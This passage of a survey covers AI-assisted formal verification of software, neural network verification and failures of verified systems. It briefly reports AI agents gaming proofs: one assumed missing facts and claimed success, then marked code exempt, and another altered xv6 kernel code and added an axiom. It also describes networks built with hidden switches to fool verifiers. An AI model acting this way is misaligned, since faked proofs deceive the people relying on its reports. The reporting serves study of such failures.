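Most of those tasks involve a single function, which makes them a poor guide to real systems. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) uses 849 tasks from Rust systems that people had already verified, including operating systems, memory allocators and storage systems. The tasks average 947 lines, more than half of them specification, compared with 32 lines in an earlier benchmark of small programs. The researchers deleted the proof of each function and asked AI agents to write a new one. The best agent succeeded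 on over 80 per cent of the tasks and took about seven minutes on each.

The agent had probably not memorised the answers, since it solved 83 per cent of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code was not yet public. It also proved 33 statements that Atmosphere's developers had not finished proving. But people had written the specifications and chosen the helper lemmas, the intermediate statements that break a long proof into short ones, and the agent received those lemmas with each task. The benchmark therefore measures how well AI fills in a proof that a person has planned.

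He and colleagues trained small language models on individual steps from the existing proofs of seL4 itself, then had a program search for new proofs by trying the steps the models suggested. The program abandoned a line of search when another tool found a counterexample to what remained to be proved. It proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a test set on which an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or 8.2 per cent. When experts used it as an assistant, it reduced their proof-writing effort by 79.8 per cent on average.

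The 77.6 per cent probably overstates how much of the original labour the program could have saved. A theorem with a one-line proof counts as much as one that took a month to prove, and nearly 40 per cent of the theorems in another seL4 set needed only one line. The models had also learned from proofs that people had spent years writing.

### Four comparisons with human work

Some teams have estimated how long work done with AI would take without it. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about the borrow checker of the Move programming language. A borrow checker stops programs from using the same data in conflicting ways. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for verification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust,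 and Lean* (2026) covers SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Microsoft uses in Windows. Inc. Russia reports that a team at an American university used AI to repeat a verification project on the Signal protocol.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move's borrow checker | 5 to 6 months (estimate) | 27 working days |
| FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme | About six weeks for a junior developer | About six hours of supervision |
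| SymCrypt algorithms | About six months for one layer of the first algorithm | About a week of agent work and a few days of human review for each further algorithm |
| Signal protocol project | Five months for three people | Half a day and under $500 |

None of these was a controlled experiment. The Move figure compares a real project with its developers' guess about a hypothetical one. Microsoft's team would have got faster at verifying algorithms even without AI, because they had to build tools and learn how to use them for the first one. Klein's team expected a saving of more than two-thirds for the same reason. Inc. Russia does not say which properties of the Signal protocol the AI proved, or whether the AI could consult the earlier proof. If it could, its task was much easier than the one the three people faced.

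Philipp compares six weeks of work, about 240 hours, with six hours of supervision. That is a fortyfold saving in time, which he reduces to twentyfold to allow for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. He calls the comparison illustrative. FrodoKEM and two other modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees for the AI models.

The results of those hours of work were also limited. An agent wrote the specifications and a person reviewed them. For FrodoKEM, the verifier proved that the program never overflows, reads outside its data or fails in similar ways, but not that it encrypts correctly. The collection includes full proofs for some simpler parts, such as the standard AES cipher, but for none of the communication protocols.

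The supervision was necessary. When an agent could not prove part of one module, it told the verifier to assume the missing facts and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent later began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. He could not ban exemptions too, because code that uses the network needs them.

### An operating system in 102 days

The best-documented large case is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Nobody had designed the code with proof in mind, and the work exposed ten bugs.

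Their theorem is about the compiled kernel, so it does not assume that the compiler is correct. It describes how the kernel behaves on a detailed model of an eight-core RISC-V computer that includes interrupts, disk transfers and power failures. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything, or that data will not leak from one process to another.

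Agents running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq for the project. That is 190 lines per line of the kernel, or 109 counting only the parts specific to the kernel. The ratio for seL4 was 23. Part of the difference comes from working with individual machine instructions, and part from the agents' style. To save typing, a person would use a general tactic that searches for the next steps. The agents often wrote the steps out because Rocq checks such proofs faster. The length of a proof is therefore no longer a good measure of the effort behind it.

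The project took 102 days. Even if both authors worked on it every day, that is 204 person-days, less than one person-year. Per line of code, this is at most one-fifteenth of the human effort that seL4 required. AI does not account for the whole reduction, because the authors could also use logical tools and a hardware model that did not exist in 2009. They are also unusually well qualified, since both have worked on verified file systems for years and Kaashoek co-wrote the original xv6.

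The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including the rental of several computers. But this was a flat fee, which doesn't reflect how heavily the agents used the service. They read 174 billion tokens (short pieces of text), nearly all of which the provider had already processed and could reuse cheaply. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, the reused text alone would have cost about $86,000, which is still small compared with 20 years of salaries.

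The authors typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. Most asked an agent to finish a particular proof. Choosing abstractions was harder, and the authors say agents are not at all good at it. The agents' first specifications for the file system described the bytes in each disk block, and these became too long and fragile to use. The authors had the agents write specifications about files and directories instead, and the agents then completed the proofs.

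Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal. The researchers then threw the work away and stated the goal more precisely. In three cases they needed three attempts. They concluded that they had not fully understood these problems when they assigned them.

They also had to watch what the agents were proving. One agent could not complete a proof because of a bug it had not detected, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom. Late in the project, the authors learned that their theorem about crashes was nearly worthless because it assumed the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither author had read in full. They corrected the theorem and had the agents prove the new version.

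To understand what the final theorem means, people need to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines that describe the processor, rather than 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Most of the processor description comes from a model that the RISC-V organisation maintains.

### Signal's compiled code

Google DeepMind announced a larger proof on 10 November 2026. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) describe how AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal's software down to its machine instructions. The work took four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models drafted the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one.

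Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement mentions over three million lines of Lean, but press reports give a total of about 6.5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides that total into 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million showing that the machine instructions implement it. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that people have to trust some 26,000 lines describing the machine and the properties to be proved. The proof also assumes that the most basic cryptographic operations are correct.

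The agents marked 1 per cent of the code for people to look at again. If this refers to the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines, which is a lot to review in a month.

To test the specifications, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the agents proved that the altered code was insecure, so the specifications were strong enough to rule out at least those two errors.

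Four weeks is elapsed time, so it cannot be compared with seL4's 20 person-years of labour without knowing the size of the team. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not disclose the cost. The researchers also acknowledged that they had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller parts of the code. The half-day project in the table was a separate effort, and Inc. Russia describes the manual work that preceded it as similar, not identical.

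### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof covers one version of a program. When seL4's developers added a feature that changed less than 5 per cent of the code, updating the proof took them about one person-year. Proofs that depend on SMT solvers can also fail after changes that should not matter. For software that changes every week, maintaining the proof could take more work than writing it did.

AI has made it much easier to update a proof when the code changes. The xv6 proof is about the compiled kernel, so even a small edit to the source can move addresses throughout the program and break proofs that refer to them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof to a new version of the source 26 times. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and needed two prompts. The slowest took 12 hours, partly because the new code added a check that required a change to the specification. The updates they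 could measure took 1.8 per cent of the agents' total working time.

Agents can also move a whole proof to another proof assistant. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent do the same for xv6, with far less supervision than the original proof needed. The Lean version is about half as long and takes about a fifth of the time to check. In both cases the agents had a complete proof to follow.

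Changing a specification is much slower. If engineers strengthen the specification of one system call, they may have to revise many other specifications and proofs that rely on it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich call this the slowest part of their work. They would find that a specification was too weak, strengthen it, try again and find the next weakness, and each round took about an hour. They shortened the process by having several agents criticise a plan before it was carried out.

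### What is still expensive

People still do most of the work of deciding what a system should guarantee, and AI is only beginning to take over parts of it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents one agent that turns an ordinary-language description into formal statements and another that proves them. Separating the agents prevents the prover from choosing an easier statement, but somebody still has to judge whether the statement matches the description. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, two leaders of the seL4 work, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

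Size is the other open problem. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, roughly 6,000 times as many as xv6. If the requirements grew in proportion to code size, verifying the kernel would take $18 million in subscriptions, 7.6 billion lines of proof, and up to about 5,000 person-years of expert supervision. A large company could afford the subscriptions, but finding that much expert time would be much harder.

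Costs may not grow in proportion to the size of the system. Much of the xv6 effort went into a framework that later projects can reuse, which would make a larger system cheaper per line. But larger systems also have more parts that can interfere with each other, and every new device needs its own model. Infobae reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired the method still has a long way to go before it can cover all the world's software.

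Researchers could test whether cost still limits proof for large systems by applying the same methods to existing systems of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines, and recording all human hours, including time spent on specifications. If the hours per line stayed level or fell as systems grew, cost would only slow verification, and more money would buy more of it. If they rose steeply with size, even as AI models improved, cost would still block proof for large systems. Researchers would also have to publish their failures. Philipp's agents completed every module they attempted, apart from a brief attempt to prove P ≠ NP, but teams that give up on a proof seldom write a paper about it.

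## How far can neural networks be verified?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich could verify xv6 because people had designed it in parts, and someone could state what each part was for. A neural network is instead produced by training, which adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and people rarely know what any one number does. The network is still a program, and a simple one. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a short function to the total. A common choice is relu(x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

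Finding something worth proving is often harder. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give the example of a classifier for pictures of animals. It is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore mostly prove robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the answer. For a picture x labelled "dog" and a limit ε, the claim is that "dog" gets the highest score for every picture whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most ε.

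Testing cannot establish that a network gives the same label to every picture close to a given picture x, because there are too many to try. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, there are more than 10^1,465 possible pictures. A proof covers all of these, but it does not cover pictures further from x or show that the label is right. If a network labels a picture of a dog as a cat, a verifier can prove that it gives every nearby picture the same wrong label.

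### Why an exact answer is expensive

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that deciding whether any input in a given region leads a network to a forbidden output is NP-complete. Deciding whether the network is robust, meaning that no such input exists, is therefore coNP-complete. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

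Turning a SAT formula into a network helps show the difficulty. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "x or y or not z" is broken only when z is 1 and x and y are both 0. The unit relu(z − x − y) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for the other seven combinations. Adding the outputs of one such unit for each condition gives the number of broken conditions.

The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a second output, which adds up x − relu(2x − 1) over all the variables. This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve SAT quickly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with only four units in each layer.

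### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

A network with two units shows the main techniques. Let

y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a),

with a and b between 0 and 1. The output is the distance between a and b, so it is never more than 1.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1, which gives y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak, because the method doesn't account for the fact that a − b and b − a cannot both be 1. Splitting the problem into two cases gives y ≤ 1. If a ≥ b, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs b − a, which is also at most 1.

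Straight lines can prove the same bound without a split. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The variables cancel because the lines show how the two units depend on a and b. Carrying such lines through a network layer by layer is called linear bound propagation, and graphics processors (GPUs) can do it for many units at once.

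Bounding each unit with lines does not always give the true maximum. For example, if z = a − b, the function y = relu(z) − 2 relu(z − 0.5) has a true maximum of 0.5. The verifier now also needs a line below the second unit, and any line k(z − 0.5) with k between 0 and 1 is valid. With k = 0 the bound is y ≤ 1, and with the best choice, k = 1/4, it is y ≤ 0.75. The verifier can prove the bound of 0.5 by splitting on the sign of z. If z is negative, both units output 0, so y = 0. If z is at least 0, the first unit outputs z, and choosing k = 1/2 for the second gives y ≤ z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5.

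Larger networks need the same steps many times. If 300 units could each be on or off within the region, there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. A branch-and-bound verifier starts by bounding the output over the whole region. If that bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier picks an undecided unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate branches, and bounds the output in each. Fixing one unit often decides others, as it did when z was negative. If the verifier proves the property for a branch after fixing ten units, it has covered up to 2^290 combinations.

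In the worst case, a verifier still has to check nearly every combination of states for the undecided units. Verification time also depends on how the network is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University have a tool that rewrites a network so that more units are undecided, without changing the function it computes. They use it to make harder test problems for verifiers.

### What the verifiers can handle

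An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools on 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 tasks involving 553 networks. α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned linear bounds with branch-and-bound, won both years. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it over two months.

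A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for giving up. Whoever proposes a set of tasks chooses the time limits, which are often about 100 seconds per task. The networks vary enormously in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
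| Vision transformers that classify pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large but take only five numbers as input. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, and its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture.

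Having few inputs also makes better specifications possible. The five inputs to ACAS Xu describe the position and speed of two aircraft, so engineers can write requirements that are meaningful to a pilot. One such requirement limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It covers a large region of real situations rather than small variations on one example. When Katz and colleagues first checked such properties in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished, whereas the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

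Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. One set of tasks uses two transformers that classify small pictures with about 60 per cent accuracy. The α,β-CROWN team shrank them to only two or three layers to make verification feasible. Each task is to prove that changing each colour value in a picture by at most one brightness level does not change the answer.

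The rankings do not show what share of the tasks the tools solved, because the best tool on each set scores 100 however many tasks it fails. Some proposers also leave out tasks that a simple method can prove. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, obtained a better measure outside the contest by running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. The tool settled 95 per cent of them.

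That is a high share, but Kaulen had trained the classifiers to be easy to verify, and they paid for it in accuracy. These are his results for two that sort pictures into ten classes, with changes of up to two brightness levels:

| | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Not settled in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower network | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

Classifiers trained without this constraint get well over 95 per cent of such pictures right. The wider network might be the more robust of the two if most of the unsettled questions turned out in its favour, but the verifier ran out of time before it could settle them. When Kaulen allowed changes of eight levels, the narrower network was correct on 57 per cent of the pictures and provably robust on 35 per cent.

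Users also have to trust the verifier. The competition requires tools to give evidence for a counterexample, but when they report that a property holds, they do not have to give a proof that a small kernel could check. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers may notice only if another tool finds a counterexample. So they include networks with known answers, some built from SAT formulas and others with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

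### Networks that run in a loop

All of these tasks concern a single pass through a network. But a network that steers a car runs many times a second, and each decision affects its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition for verifying such controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 problems.

Verification can become undecidable when a network has loops. Bournez and colleagues prove that a network with four inputs and four outputs can simulate any Turing machine when its outputs are fed back as its next inputs. The network stores the machine's tape as a number whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3, which stand for 0 and 1. The number lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if its leading digit is 1, and between 3/4 and 1 if it is 3. The gap between these ranges allows ReLU units to distinguish the two digits. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting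 the leading digit moves to the next cell, and dividing by 4 makes room for a new leading digit.

Whether the loop ever reaches a forbidden region is then undecidable, by the halting theorem. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable. It is NP-complete if the limit is small enough to write out as tally marks, but it provably takes exponential time in the worst case if the limit is written in binary, where 40 digits can stand for a trillion steps.

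The undecidability result depends on numbers with unlimited digits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, enough for about 12 cells of tape. Four such numbers have at most 2^128 combinations of values, so the question is decidable in principle for a real network of this kind, as it is for any machine with finite memory.

Fixed precision does not always make verification easier. In 2021 Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić showed that verifying the exact behaviour of a network that uses low-precision integers is PSPACE-hard, even for a single pass through the network. Rounding breaks the piecewise-linear structure that verification methods rely on for networks with exact real-number arithmetic.

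Transformers are hard to verify partly because they can read text of any length. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* that the problem is undecidable in general. Sälzer, Lange and Alsmann (2024) showed that fixed-width numbers make it decidable for some classes of transformer, though it can still take exponential time. Limiting the length of the text also makes it decidable, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens still allows about 10^5,107 texts of 1,000 tokens.

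Jiang and colleagues also show that undecidability may matter little in particular cases. They work with C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can learn to compute. One C-RASP program checks whether brackets match by counting opening and closing brackets from left to right. No algorithm can determine for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any text. Yet the researchers constructed and verified each of their examples within five minutes by translating the programs into a form that existing model checkers can read. Their method builds the programs from examples of correct behaviour instead of extracting them from a trained transformer, so the proofs apply to the programs and not to any network in use.

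### Rounding that a proof leaves out

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after nearly every operation, and the result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1, but 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 because 2^24 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has.

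Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and wrong about the deployed one, and show how an attacker could exploit the difference. Suppose one unit of a network computes the sum above, and later layers reverse the classifier's answers if the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so the answers are never reversed and a proof of robustness for the ideal network is valid. On a machine that adds the numbers in the first order, the result is 0 and the classifier gives the wrong answers. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that respond to the precision or the order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

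Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch. For an honestly built network, rounding matters mainly when two scores are almost equal. The attack is a more serious concern when the network comes from a supplier or AI system that has a reason to deceive the verifier. A verifier could in principle allow for every order of operations, but Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation. Another option is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

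The competition has had a milder version of the same problem. Until 2026 its organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could be marked correct. The organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed version of the software and require its input to obey the rules exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

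### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Branch-and-bound treats a network as a collection of units and does not use information about what they do together. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. They trained small transformers to find the largest of a few numbers and tried to prove how often the transformers were right.

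With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the transformer on all of them proves its accuracy, but the work grows 64-fold with each extra number. The researchers examined the weights and found that the transformer attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can follow the same two steps, checking that larger numbers attract more attention and that the copying works, and then allowing for the worst effect the other numbers could have. This takes closer to 64^3, or about 262,000, checks.

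Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism led to tighter bounds. But the shortest proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the transformers achieved. The trained weights match the explanation of the mechanism only approximately. The mismatches mostly cancel out when the network runs, but a short proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up, and this allowance grows with every step.

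Later in 2024 Wilson Wu, Gross and others applied the method to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took about a third of the time of trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to the ReLU layers of transformers that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

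These networks are tiny, and the correct answer to each task can be defined in one line of mathematics. The results suggest that interpretability research, which tries to work out how networks compute their answers, could eventually make proofs about larger networks easier. Researchers would first have to explain those networks far more completely than they can now, because a proof has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out.

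### What can be proved about a language model

Verification of transformers that process language "still remains at a very early stage", according to Liu, Zhang and Zhao's *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). They work on small models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Each word enters the model as a list of numbers, and they prove that the model's verdict stays the same if the numbers for certain words change slightly.

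Transformers are hard to bound because they multiply uncertain quantities. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most p and at most q. The smaller of the two is the tighter bound, but it is not linear, and carrying both bounds through every layer would take exponential time. Liu and colleagues rewrite the smaller of p and q as p − relu(p − q) so they can use existing methods for relu units. This gave tighter bounds on most of their 1,400 tasks.

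One set of tasks in VNN-COMP comes closer to a safety requirement. Its small networks recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks for medical advice. The proposers generated variants of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into points in 30 dimensions, and took the smallest box containing those points. A proof shows that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the points, so a new wording of the same question might fall outside the box.

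Modern chatbots use far larger networks. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, has about 400 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as the transformers that classify pictures in VNN-COMP. An output filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose can still guarantee some things, such as that every reply follows a required format, without anyone analysing the network.

Developers can also prove which computation took place. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

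Checking a cryptographic proof of a computation takes much less computing than repeating it, because random tests can expose errors in long calculations. Suppose a provider says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r instead of repeating the full multiplication. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Because it relies on such tests, a cryptographic proof leaves a tiny chance of accepting a wrong result, unlike a proof in Lean.

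Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Producing proofs for this model takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running it normally. Anthropic and its partners proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

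*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, points out that by default FlashProve checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. FlashProve can check a stored reply in full only against a looser standard, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a complete, shorter one. It also replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers, because ordinary rounding would make the exact result depend on the hardware. This version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another.

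Sable proves whole replies, including any random choices between tokens, but it too needs a whole-number version of the model. For one model, that version's top choice matched the original's 86 per cent of the time. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that neither approach proves anything about the model providers actually run. Song would check randomly chosen pieces of the normal computation and allow for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because under the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

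Even a perfect proof of this kind would be equally valid for a helpful reply and a dangerous one, but it could still support safety work indirectly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to be able to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. The tests would then provide the assurance about behaviour, and the proof would show that their results apply to the deployed model.

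Proving that a model gives only harmless answers would require a definition of "harmless answer" that a verifier could use. Nobody has one, just as nobody has one for a picture of a dog. Developers could train a second network to score answers for harm and define a harmless answer as one that gets a low score. That definition is precise, but a verifier would have to analyse both networks, and the proof would show only that every answer gets a low score, which a harmful answer could also get if the second network scored it wrongly.

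Robustness is a poor substitute, because a small change to a question should sometimes reverse the answer. A model that answered "yes" to both "Is it safe to mix these cleaning products?" and "Is it unsafe to mix these cleaning products?" would be robust to that change, but one of its answers would be wrong.

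## Where do verified systems still fail?

Engineers have used verified compilers and cryptographic libraries long enough to have a record of their failures. Most have one of four causes: a bug in unverified code next to the verified part, a specification that requires the wrong thing, a false assumption about the trusted base, or an error in the proof.

### 106 million attempts to break a compression library

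De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib. Its central theorem is that decompression recovers the original data at every compression level.

In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described a weekend spent trying to break a library verified in Lean. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. He then told Claude to attack what was left. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on past attacks on zlib. The fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the Lean code, but found two bugs.

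One bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several billion gigabytes crashed the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the code. kirancodes had at first counted it among the verified parts, so even a careful tester can misjudge which code a proof covers.

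The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and reads the whole file into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Every version of Lean up to then had this bug, so it also affected programs unrelated to compression.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, while attackers can send other files. The fuzzers found no memory errors mainly because Lean prevents most of them, so an unverified Lean program would probably have done about as well on that part of the test.

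### Bugs next to the proof

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published tests of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They found more than 325 bugs, including many in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. In CompCert, a verified compiler, they found errors in the front end, which was unverified at the time, but none in the verified optimisation passes after about six years of processor time.

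They also found a false assumption about the trusted base. One PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but CompCert's formal description of the processor set no limit. For programs that needed a lot of stack memory, CompCert could produce an instruction that does not exist. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to keep shared data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

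Firefox and Linux both include code from the cryptographic library HACL*. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated it into 135,000 lines of C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the additional 1,800 or so lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different machines.

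### Thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries

Bhargavan now leads Cryspen, which developed libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. The library includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standard methods for exchanging keys and signing data that are meant to withstand quantum computers. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* lists Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal among the users of libcrux's ML-KEM code.

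In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA code could generate different keys from the same starting value on two computers. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptography auditing company Symbolic Software, traces this to an unverified substitute for a processor instruction that some chips lack. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software then searched for more flaws. His *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, of which nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs.

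One of the nine concerns how hpke-rs numbers its messages. It uses each number to compute a value that must never occur twice with the same key, because a repeat can let an eavesdropper recover messages. The counter had 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages it returned to zero and the values began to repeat. A server sending 1,000 messages a second under one key would reach that point in 50 days. The code checked for overflow, but against a limit that no 32-bit number can reach.

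Symbolic Software's *CE Labs' Approach to TLS* (2026) reports more bugs in related projects. One project, which connects libcrux to a popular library for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, rejected about three-quarters of valid signatures of a common type. Each signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the standard encoding puts an extra zero byte in front of any number whose first bit is 1. The code accepted only numbers encoded in exactly 32 bytes. About half of all numbers pass, so both numbers in a signature pass about a quarter of the time. Connecting to a few ordinary websites would have exposed this bug.

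Bertie, a TLS program, had been the subject of verification research, but its client accepted a certificate from anyone, including one an attacker had made for someone else's website. An attacker could therefore impersonate the website, and proofs about the rest of the protocol would do little to protect the user.

### Errors inside specifications and proofs

The four remaining vulnerabilities are more unusual. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes three of them, all in ML-KEM.

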